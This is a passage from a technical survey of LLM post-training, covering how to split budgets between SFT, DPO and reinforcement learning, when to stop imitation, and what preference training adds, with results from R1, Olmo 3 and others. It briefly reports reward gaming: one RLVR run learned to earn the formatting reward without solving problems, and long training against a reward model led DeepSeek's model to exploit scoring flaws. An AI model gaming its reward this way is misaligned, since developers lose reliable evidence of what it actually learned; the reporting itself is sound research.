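Counting examples ignores any difference in price between a demonstration and a preference. When GPT-4o produced the mathematics data, a demonstration cost \$0.0023, about twice as much as a preference at \$0.0011. At rounded prices of \$0.002 and \$0.001, a \$20 budget buys either 10,000 demonstrations or 1,000 demonstrations plus 18,000 preferences. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per preference, so a preference can cost nearly as much as a demonstration, or even more.

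In other simulations, demonstrations cost 10, 5, 1 or 0.2 times as much as preferences. At most of these prices, it was better to spend more on preferences after some initial SFT. Heavy spending on SFT made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

#### How far the result reaches

The experiments tested a switch from imitation to stored comparisons. A second offline method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from answers marked good or bad, gave similar results. Neither method lets the model learn from new answers of its own, so the best split may differ for on-policy reinforcement learning. All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Updating all the weights might move a base model to a new style more easily, but the experiments didn't test this.

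### How precise the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, followed up this work in September 2026 by asking how many different splits are good enough. If $P(r)$ is the model's score when SFT gets a share $r$ of the budget, the acceptable shares at a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \Big\}$$

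With a tolerance of 5 percent, for example, every share that reaches at least 95 percent of the best score counts. Wang and colleagues used the same four skills and five shares with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. Their models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Most runs switched from SFT to DPO, but some switched to GRPO with automatic checks or a reward model.

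With a 10 percent tolerance, the acceptable shares for most tasks covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range. Wang and colleagues recommend training the smallest model in a family at all five shares and using the midpoint of its acceptable range for larger models. In their tests, this choice met a 5 percent tolerance for the larger model 94.3 percent of the time. An even split was much less reliable. For Llama models trained to be helpful, it met the same tolerance only 20 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for shares chosen with a small model.

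A wide range of shares can be acceptable even though Raghavendra and colleagues found that a good split can match four times as much data, because extra examples bring smaller and smaller gains. Once progress has slowed, making up a loss of a few percent in the score can take thousands more examples.

The tolerance is also quite generous. If the best score is 80, a 10 percent tolerance accepts 72. Larger models have higher peak scores, so the same percentage allows a larger drop in points, and the acceptable range generally widened with model size. When Wang and colleagues instead used a fixed margin based on the smallest model's score, Llama's range in mathematics narrowed with size, to a single acceptable share for the 8-billion-parameter model. On some tasks, scores also improved little whatever the split. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 for helpfulness before training and 2.3 afterwards.

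The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples, where results were noisy. It also relies on LoRA and on training data much like the test data, so it can't establish how to split the budget for a general assistant.

The range of acceptable splits also depends on annotation prices and training time. On mathematics, more splits became acceptable as demonstrations grew more expensive, up to ten times the price of a preference pair. When the budget was GPU time, the smallest Llama model had only one acceptable split, because DPO takes two to three times as long as SFT. Wang and colleagues left pure DPO out of their tests of unequal annotation prices because it consistently did worse than the other options. Their results therefore give developers plenty of freedom over how much SFT to do before DPO, but little reason to skip it.

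### Reinforcement learning with no SFT stage

The best-known evidence that SFT can be skipped is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and earned rewards for correct results and for placing its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it suspected that human solutions would limit exploration, as they often leave out steps such as checking and reconsidering.

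R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. The full R1 model, which had two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, reached 79.8 percent. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored higher than R1, at 88.1 percent to 78.8.

Without SFT, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The model scored 46.6 on IFEval, below the base model's 58.6 and far below R1's 83.3. When DeepSeek began with SFT on a few thousand examples, the model scored 71.7 on IFEval but only 59.0 on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0. In this case, early imitation mainly made the model easier to use, and at first it made the model worse at mathematics.

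R1-Zero also started from a base model that already had a 15.6 percent success rate on AIME. If that rate held for every question, about 93 percent of groups of 16 sampled answers would contain at least one right answer. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The run shows that a strong base model can learn to reason without SFT, but it leaves open whether a weak one can.

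Skipping imitation has worked less well for smaller models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained. The one trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the one trained with SFT on R1's outputs scored 72.6. Better reinforcement learning can close part of this gap. *DAPO* (2025) started from the same base model, which scored near zero, and reached 30 with plain GRPO and 50 with an improved version. The largest single gain, from 42 to 50, came from discarding groups of answers that were all right or all wrong and sampling more prompts to replace them. Another method, VAPO, reached 60.4.

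None of these runs did as well as imitating R1. But that kind of imitation requires a teacher stronger than the model being trained, and R1 gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

The base model matters as well. Two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 36.7 and 43.3 on AIME 2024. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which started from a different 7B base model, reached 56.4, about the same as a 7B Qwen model trained on R1's answers. The training methods also differed, so the base model may not explain the whole difference.

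### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early reinforcement learning can begin. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they trained separate copies with RLVR, with SFT, and with SFT followed by RLVR. By default, SFT used one worked solution per problem. RLVR used only the final answer and a small reward for correct formatting.

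After only four billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. From ten billion tokens on, RLVR without SFT matched SFT followed by RLVR and beat SFT alone. The researchers sampled 32 answers per problem, so even at a 2 percent success rate, nearly half the problems would get at least one right answer if all were equally hard. The actual share may have been lower, because the 2 percent figure came from tests with eight worked examples in the prompt.

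The earliest successes were unreliable. Between four and ten billion tokens, some runs failed only because of a different random seed, and the headline results come from runs that worked. In one failed run, the model learned to earn the reward for formatting but hardly improved at solving the problems. Its training reward looked almost the same as a successful run's, so a developer could easily miss the failure.

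Skipping SFT worked less well on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. RLVR alone improved the model, but SFT followed by RLVR scored higher throughout pretraining. A larger model with four billion parameters had the same gap, but adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining narrowed it. A checkpoint's pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right, was also a good predictor of its score after RLVR.

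The result also depended on the number of demonstrations, and imitation was easiest to skip when good ones were scarce. The dataset averaged 23 solutions per problem. When SFT used all of them, it beat RLVR alone on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RLVR had the best pass@1.

Bansal and colleagues also found benefits from skipping SFT. Applying RLVR directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Applying it after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, perhaps because the model had already seen solutions to the same problems. SFT also reduced scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while RLVR left them almost unchanged. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times higher, which may have caused some of this drop. Averaging SFT and RLVR updates at every step gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem,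 but a lower pass@1 than either method alone.

DeepSeek and Bansal et al. both skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DeepSeek had no equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so it trained R1 on supervised data for those tasks. It also limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a reward model led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

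### Imitation inside pretraining

A model with no SFT stage may still have learned by imitation, as K2-Horizon's largest model did during mid-training. If the pretraining data contains questions with worked answers, the model practises producing such answers long before post-training begins.

DeepSeek acknowledges something similar for R1-Zero. It did not deliberately add synthetic text to the base model's training data, but it found that some web pages in the data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. DeepSeek believes this helped the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select and strengthen.

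Bansal and colleagues' model probably saw worked solutions during pretraining, although RLVR gave it none. They pretrained it on Dolmino, a collection that Ai2 assembled for OLMo 2, and about 20 percent of their data was mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) says that Ai2 built the collection partly to give models mathematical skills, and that much of its specialised data is synthetic. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote some of the mathematics, and the collection also includes GSM8K's training problems. If the data was evenly mixed, the model had trained on about 800 million tokens of mathematics by the four-billion-token checkpoint.

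The extra text that helped on MATH was of the same kind. It came from the mid-training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), and more than a billion tokens of it were synthetic solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or short programs. Bansal and colleagues treat the result as evidence that pretraining data matters more than model size. It also suggests that worked solutions in pretraining can partly replace an SFT stage.

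The two stages still aren't interchangeable. R1-Zero's low IFEval score shows that a model can have the knowledge to solve hard problems and still answer in a form users don't want. A few thousand demonstrations quickly improved the score. To find out whether imitation is necessary, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise similar models with and without worked solutions, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both. Bansal and colleagues came close, but they added mathematics to a collection that already contained plenty of it.

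## How long should imitation run before the switch?

A developer who keeps an SFT stage must decide which checkpoint to pass to reinforcement learning. Some researchers recommend training until the model has learned nearly everything the demonstrations can teach. Others recommend stopping sooner, because a model that copies the demonstrations too closely produces less varied answers for reinforcement learning to learn from. Nearly all their experiments test the switch from SFT to RLVR, mostly in mathematics.

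### Training until saturation

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument for long SFT. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, saved checkpoints along the way and ran reinforcement learning from each. Their test set had 2,157 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, including 1,317 GSM8K word problems.

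They split the final result into two parts. $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score at the end of SFT, and $A$ is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning. The gap between them is the remaining room for improvement, which they call plasticity:

$$A = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}$$

This equation is true by definition, but the experiments can test whether longer SFT raises the first term more than it lowers the second.

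No one can run reinforcement learning forever, so Ding and colleagues estimated each ceiling by fitting a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores during training. Leaving out a small offset that most of their fits set to zero, the curve is

$$P(x) = P_{\text{sft}} + \frac{A - P_{\text{sft}}}{1 + (C/x)^{B}}$$

Here $x$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, $C$ is the amount that brings half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. For the checkpoint after 7,200 SFT steps, the fit has $P_{\text{sft}} = 77.3$, $A = 84.0$, $C = 16$ and $B = 1.6$, with computation in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations). The model would score about 80.7 after 16 exaFLOPs, halfway to its ceiling, and about 83.1 after 50.

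Ding and colleagues first compared four ways of training the 7B model:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 74.3 (fitted ceiling) |
| LUFFY, a merged method that adds a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning | 72.7 (fitted ceiling) |
| SFT alone | 76.9 (peak) |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 78.1 |

SFT had much more data in this comparison, since the first two methods used only about 37,000 problems. But those two methods levelled off at about 71 even when trained on the full collection.

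Later runs used a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. It raised the best ceiling for SFT followed by reinforcement learning to 84.0. The fitted ceiling for reinforcement learning alone rose to 77.3, although the starting score and remaining room for improvement listed beside it add up to only 72.0.

#### The rule for switching

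Ding and colleagues chose the switch point using the validation loss on 199 held-out solutions. They call training stable while this loss is within 2 percent of its lowest value, mildly overfitting when it rises 2 to 10 percent above that minimum, and severely overfitting beyond 10 percent. They advise switching when the loss is flat, though they consider a slight rise tolerable.

On a set of 102,000 easy problems, switching to reinforcement learning during mild overfitting gave the highest performance ceiling. Continuing supervised fine-tuning for about 30 passes over that set left little room for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

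The rule was also tested on other models. Qwen2.5-14B was trained with SFT on a set of 55,000 examples, then given 200 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 74.5 when SFT was skipped, 78.8 after 172 SFT steps and 79.8 after 1,720, when its validation loss had flattened. The last tenfold increase in SFT added one point. The weaker Llama 3.2 3B gained more from switching later. Its best score was 65.5 when it switched before the loss had flattened and 70.4 when it switched afterwards. Without SFT, reinforcement learning only raised its score from 2.1 to 3.0.

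#### How strong the 7B result is

The ceilings for the 7B model don't rise steadily with SFT. These are some of the fits for the full dataset:

| SFT steps | Passes over the data | Score after SFT | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.2 | 69.2 | 82.5 |
| 1,080 | 0.6 | 73.0 | 80.1 |
| 3,600 | 2 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| 7,200 | 4 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| 10,800 | 6 | 77.7 | 83.1 |
| 14,080 | 8 | 76.2 | 84.0 |

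Ding and colleagues use the 720-step checkpoint, which had a ceiling of 80.7, as their example of switching too early. But the 360-step checkpoint had a ceiling of 82.5, only 1.5 points below the best, after a twentieth of the SFT computation. The fits had an average error of about 0.86 points on held-out data, so a 1.5-point gap isn't decisive.

A ceiling also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning a model needs to approach it. According to the fitted curves, 50 exaFLOPs of reinforcement learning would bring the 360-step checkpoint to about 79.2 and the 7,200-step checkpoint to 83.1. If the developer put all the computation saved by stopping SFT early into reinforcement learning, the 360-step checkpoint would reach about 81.9, though this is a long extrapolation. Long SFT therefore leads by about four points when the reinforcement learning budget is fixed, but by only about one point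 when the total budget is fixed.

Longer SFT also helped outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reinforcement learning reached a best score of 51 when it started from the 360-step checkpoint and 57 when it started from the 10,800-step one.

### Stopping sooner

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the common assumption that the best model after SFT will also be best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours, and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a linear fit on the post-SFT score explained only 43 percent of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

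Repeated data was one reason SFT scores didn't reliably predict performance after reinforcement learning. Mistral-Nemo 12B's SFT score kept improving through four passes over the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. In another comparison, eight passes over the same data gave a better SFT score than two, but a visibly worse model after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly, because they resembled what the model already wrote, but led to lower final scores than training on a random selection.

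Kang and colleagues don't recommend minimal SFT, however. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. They also point out that separate teams often run SFT and reinforcement learning, each optimising its own scores, so the SFT team can meet its target and still produce a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

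Meta had already drawn a similar lesson from developing its Llama 4 models. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of its 2025 account, too much SFT may constrain the reinforcement learning that follows. The account is Meta's report of its own experience and doesn't give a stopping point for SFT.

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SFT checkpoint with the highest score often wasn't the best one for reinforcement learning, because it had drifted too far from the base model's distribution of answers. This drift, called distributional forgetting, can happen before ordinary overfitting begins. In the paper's mathematics experiments, checkpoints with the most varied answers consistently did better after reinforcement learning.

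Other researchers have seen similar problems in different settings:

- **Reasoning with tools:** *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs (passes over the data) of SFT. The runs that started from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, even though the epoch-16 checkpoint scored higher than the epoch-8 one before reinforcement learning.
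- **Navigating software screens:** In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), the model with one epoch of SFT began reinforcement learning with lower rewards than models with up to five, but learned faster and finished with the highest.
- **Wireless signal problems:** The developers of *SignalReasoner* (2026) got noticeably worse results from the final SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one, so they used an intermediate checkpoint in all later experiments.

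*SPEAR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B did best on MATH when 30 percent of the training data was used for SFT and the rest for reinforcement learning. Because more SFT data meant less reinforcement learning data, this experiment can't separate the effects of too much imitation from those of too little reinforcement learning.

### How a better imitator can be harder to improve

Most of these researchers blame a loss of variety in the model's answers. GRPO learns from a problem only when some of the model's answers to it are better than others. Suppose two checkpoints each get half of all their answers right, but the first succeeds half the time on every problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. If each checkpoint answers every problem eight times, over 99 percent of the first one's groups of answers will contain both successes and failures. None of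 the second one's will, so GRPO can't learn from them.

Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the general formula. With right-or-wrong rewards, a success rate of $p$ and groups of $g$ answers, the variance within a group is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

For groups of eight, this is about 0.22 when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. SFT can push a model towards these extremes because each pass makes the same example answers more likely and the alternatives less likely.

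Aphale and Liu tested this on code by giving Qwen2.5-Coder-3B between 1 and 5.8 epochs of SFT, then running GRPO with three random seeds. Longer SFT raised the model's single-attempt score before GRPO but lowered its peak pass@10 during GRPO from 0.806 to 0.481. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the checkpoints' final scores moved closer together but their order did not reverse.

#### A threshold without a penalty

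Less variety isn't always harmful, however. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to control exactly what a small Qwen model knew. SFT taught the model two separate skills: recalling facts from training and using facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then trained it on questions that needed both.

One study started reinforcement learning (RL) from four supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints. At a training loss of about 0.44, the model hadn't learned the skills well enough, and the results after RL were poor. Those results were much better when RL started at a loss of 0.16, although the SFT model itself was only moderately better. They were best at a loss of about 0.05 and were no worse at 0.0004, when the model had nearly memorised its training data.

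Between the last two checkpoints, the model's average entropy fell from 0.129 to 0.071. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the model had become much more certain. It could still improve, possibly because SFT and reinforcement learning used different questions. The model had memorised answers to questions that tested the skills separately, not to the combined questions used later in reinforcement learning.

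The content of SFT mattered a great deal in this experiment. After reinforcement learning on the combined questions, models that had first learned the separate skills averaged 48.8 percent on questions with unfamiliar relationships, compared with 31.5 percent for models whose SFT had used the combined questions. In one comparison, the two kinds of model had started with nearly identical entropy.

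### Changing the SFT loss

A developer can also change the SFT loss instead of stopping SFT sooner. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of SFT losses on logic puzzles, following each with the same GRPO training. The ranking of the losses after GRPO differed substantially from their ranking after SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that trained only on tokens the model already considered likely gave the best score after SFT and the worst after GRPO.

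They explain these reversals by a mismatch between the teacher's solutions and what the student would write. A teacher may take a step that works only because it can complete the difficult steps that follow. A student that copies that step but can't complete the rest will rarely succeed from there.

Their method, PEAR, gives such steps less weight. For the token at position $t$, the default version calculates

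$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

and multiplies that token's SFT loss by $G_t$. The product compares how likely the student and the teacher are to write the rest of the solution, and $\gamma$, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Suppose two tokens remain, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is $0.06/0.72$, so the current token gets about a twelfth of its normal weight. In practice, PEAR limits each token's effect on the product, because multiplying hundreds of ratios would otherwise make the weights unstable.

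After GRPO, Qwen3-4B averaged 43 percent on five mathematics benchmarks with PEAR and 39 percent with ordinary SFT. Qwen3-8B averaged 41 percent with PEAR and 35 percent with ordinary SFT. The largest gain was for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Its pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 35 percent with PEAR and 5 percent with ordinary SFT. That gap probably overstates the usual benefit, since ordinary SFT seems to have damaged this model badly. After ordinary SFT and GRPO, it got only 1 percent of its AIME 2024 answers right.

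Looking ahead was important to the result. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token by its own ratio alone, three of four Qwen3 models did worse than with ordinary SFT. PEAR also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which may not be available for closed models, but probabilities from a different open model could be used instead. On logic puzzles, the best substitute matched the original teacher on pass@1.

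Other methods are meant to limit how much SFT changes the model. Li and colleagues' Adaptive Early-Stop Loss balances learning new patterns against preserving the base model's distribution. In their mathematics tests, it did better than stopping ordinary SFT at the point of greatest diversity. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that left the model with higher entropy. The model started reinforcement learning slowly but eventually overtook one trained with standard SFT. PEAR did better than this method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on mathematics competitions.

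### Why the advice conflicts

Part of the disagreement is about what saturation means. Ding and colleagues define it by the loss on held-out solutions, while Kang and colleagues mainly warn against choosing the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, which can keep rising after the held-out loss has started to climb. Kang and colleagues also found that held-out loss predicted final results much better than the score did, so both groups would avoid a heavily overfitted checkpoint. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) confuses the two positions when it cites Ding and colleagues, who recommend training to saturation, as evidence that early checkpoints are better.

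Dataset size explains another part. With 889,000 examples, Ding and colleagues could train their model for about eight epochs without lowering its ceiling. With 1,000 examples, the ceiling fell from 77.0 after the first epoch to 75.9 after the fifth, even though the SFT score rose from 68.6 to 74.1 over the first four epochs. Kang and colleagues warn about this pattern, and it appears in the main study in favour of long SFT. The number of epochs is therefore a poor stopping rule unless the developer also considers dataset size.

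Repetition can't explain every reversal, however. Zhang and colleagues normally trained for just one epoch, and Li and colleagues found harmful drift before overfitting.

The right amount of imitation also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.2 3B could hardly learn from reinforcement learning until SFT had taught it to solve problems. Qwen3-4B, which Kang and colleagues also tested, reached about the same final score regardless of how many SFT examples it saw, and repeated passes over the SFT data lowered that score. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result for models that work with images: SFT before reinforcement learning helped mainly when the base model was weak.

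Some of the conflict may also come from the reinforcement learning algorithm. When Ding and colleagues started plain GRPO from a saturated checkpoint, the model's performance collapsed, but GRPO with DAPO's filter for uninformative groups improved steadily to 78.1 from the same checkpoint. Kang and colleagues used GRPO, as did Aphale and Liu, so their choice of algorithm may have made long SFT look more harmful than it has to be. To test this, researchers would need to run both algorithms from a series of SFT checkpoints. The algorithm probably doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' results, since PEAR also helped when they replaced GRPO with DAPO.

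### Which signals can a developer use?

Four measurements are available before reinforcement learning starts:

| Signal | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score after SFT | Some correlation with the final score in Kang and colleagues | Can rise while the final result gets worse |
| Loss on held-out solutions | Ding and colleagues on three models, Kang and colleagues on two | May miss the early drift that Li and colleagues found |
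| Pass@k with a large $k$ | Kang and colleagues on two models | Rankings did not always hold across SFT losses in Zhang and colleagues |
| Entropy or variety of answers | Li and colleagues in mathematics, Aphale and Liu in code | Lower entropy did no harm in Cheng and colleagues |

Held-out loss has the broadest support and takes little compute to measure. Kang and colleagues tested it by repeatedly fitting a line on half their SFT models and using that line to predict the final scores of the other half. When they varied the number of examples and epochs, held-out loss explained 88 percent of the variation in final scores for Llama and 79 percent for Mistral, compared with 57 and 29 percent for the SFT score.

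Minimum loss can be compared between models only when it is measured on the same held-out solutions, so Kang and colleagues didn't use it to compare datasets. Ding and colleagues tested every model on one shared set, which let them make that comparison. They found that datasets with a lower minimum loss had higher ceilings (a correlation of −0.92).

A fixed loss target doesn't work across projects. Cheng and colleagues got their best result at a training loss of about 0.05, but in *SignalReasoner* the final checkpoint, at a loss of 0.36, was already too late. The developer has to look at the shape of the curve for the data in use.

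Pass@k works better for comparing datasets. Kang and colleagues generated 256 answers per problem and estimated pass@64 from them. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate for any $k$ is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers a problem correctly in two of 256 attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is below 1 percent, but its pass@64 is about 44 percent. Pass@64 can therefore reveal rare successes that reinforcement learning could make common. Across different selections of SFT data, the ranking by pass@64 correlated with the final ranking at 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with about 0.7 for the SFT score. Measuring pass@64 takes a lot of compute when answers are long, because each checkpoint must generate at least 64 per problem.

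Entropy takes little compute to measure but is harder to interpret, because it also reflects differences in wording that don't affect whether an answer is right. Li and colleagues also measured self-BLEU, which scores how much a model's answers overlap. Both measures are useful for detecting a sudden drop in variety, but no one has established a safe level that applies across tasks.

Kang and colleagues suggest combining the two predictors they tested. A developer first drops any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranks the rest by pass@64. Predicting the final score itself requires full reinforcement learning runs from a few checkpoints to calibrate the estimate. Short trial runs are less reliable because a checkpoint that improves slowly at first can still finish ahead, as in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

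## What does training on comparisons add, and what does it damage?

A developer with a good SFT checkpoint can move straight to reinforcement learning or train on comparisons first. Unlike most leading developers, Ai2 kept a separate DPO stage for Olmo 3 and released the checkpoint from every stage. Much of the evidence about what comparisons add and damage therefore comes from that one model family.

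### What a comparison can teach

In the bridge example, SFT never trains on the wrong summary, however often the model writes it. DPO trains on both summaries, and each update moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Both terms are sums over tokens. The two summaries are identical up to the word "until", so the contributions of the shared tokens cancel. The remaining training signal almost entirely pushes the model towards "March" and away from "May". When the model itself wrote the rejected answer, training on the comparison discourages one of the model's own habits.

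Comparisons can also make a model better than its demonstrators, because people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't write. Suppose a model's answers vary in quality exactly as its demonstrators' do. If quality follows a normal distribution and a labeler always picks the better of two answers, the chosen answers will average 0.56 standard deviations above the demonstrators' mean. Training on those choices should raise the model's average, and the labeler can then compare the improved answers. SFT on the original demonstrations offers no similar way to surpass them.

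### Learning from a gap in quality

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the gap between two answers, which they call the delta, even if it already writes answers as good as the better one.

The first test used something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

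| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, as its examples did. DPO increased the number of headings far beyond that in either answer of a pair, until nearly every word was a heading. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better, but not how many were enough.

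The same approach worked for general quality. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed every answer from models roughly as strong as Llama 3 or stronger. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before further training, 56.1 after SFT on the remaining preferred answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs. In a stricter test, the model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so none of the training answers came from a better model. Its average rose by 0.4 points with DPO and fell by 1.2 with SFT on its own answers.

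A model that had been through SFT but not yet preference training gained more. Ai2 had trained Tülu 3's 8B model on preferences that GPT-4o selected from the answers of many strong models, at an annotation cost of about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with pairs in which an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B was always preferred to one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The SFT checkpoint averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Ai2's data raised its average to 63.0 and the Qwen pairs raised it to 63.4, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself averaged only 57.5. About a third of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat answers.

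Widening the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers helped up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. But DPO made the student worse when a 72B model supplied the preferred answers and a 32B or 14B model supplied the rejected ones. The probability of both answers fell during training, so the student may have been learning to avoid answers that were better than its own.

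#### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes-or-no questions by weighing up the features of an input. A student learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, with weights $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, with weights $\theta_r$. The student's own prediction cancels out of the update, much as the shared words cancel in the bridge example. Averaged over inputs, the update points in the direction

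$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the correct weights, scaled to length one, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the first and second teachers' weights make with $\theta^*$. The overlap between the update and $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. With many features, the errors of randomly chosen teachers are mostly unrelated to the student's, so they do little harm if training stops in time. For example, teachers with 70 and 60 percent accuracy can improve a student with 80 percent accuracy. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90 percent of such pairs would improve the student.

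Real language models aren't randomly chosen teachers. If large models consistently differ from small ones in some bad habit, the gap between them will reflect that habit as well as the difference in skill.

### Does it help before reinforcement learning?

Ai2 built Olmo 3's preference data on the same principle. For its reasoning models, Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. A development checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before training on these pairs. DPO raised the average to 72.9, while more SFT on the preferred answers alone, starting from the same checkpoint, lowered it to 64.5.

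*Olmo 3* takes this drop as a sign that the model had little left to gain from imitation, and suggests that the new answers were weaker than those the model had already copied. That explanation is a guess. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, and in Geng and colleagues' tests, SFT helped whenever the teacher was stronger than the student.

Ai2 then tested whether the DPO stage still helped when reinforcement learning followed it. It ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning from the 7B SFT checkpoint and 1,000 from the DPO checkpoint. The rewards came mainly from automatic checks, with a language model judging general chat, so this experiment tests adding comparisons before RLVR. The average below covers ten benchmarks, and the table lists seven of them.

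| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
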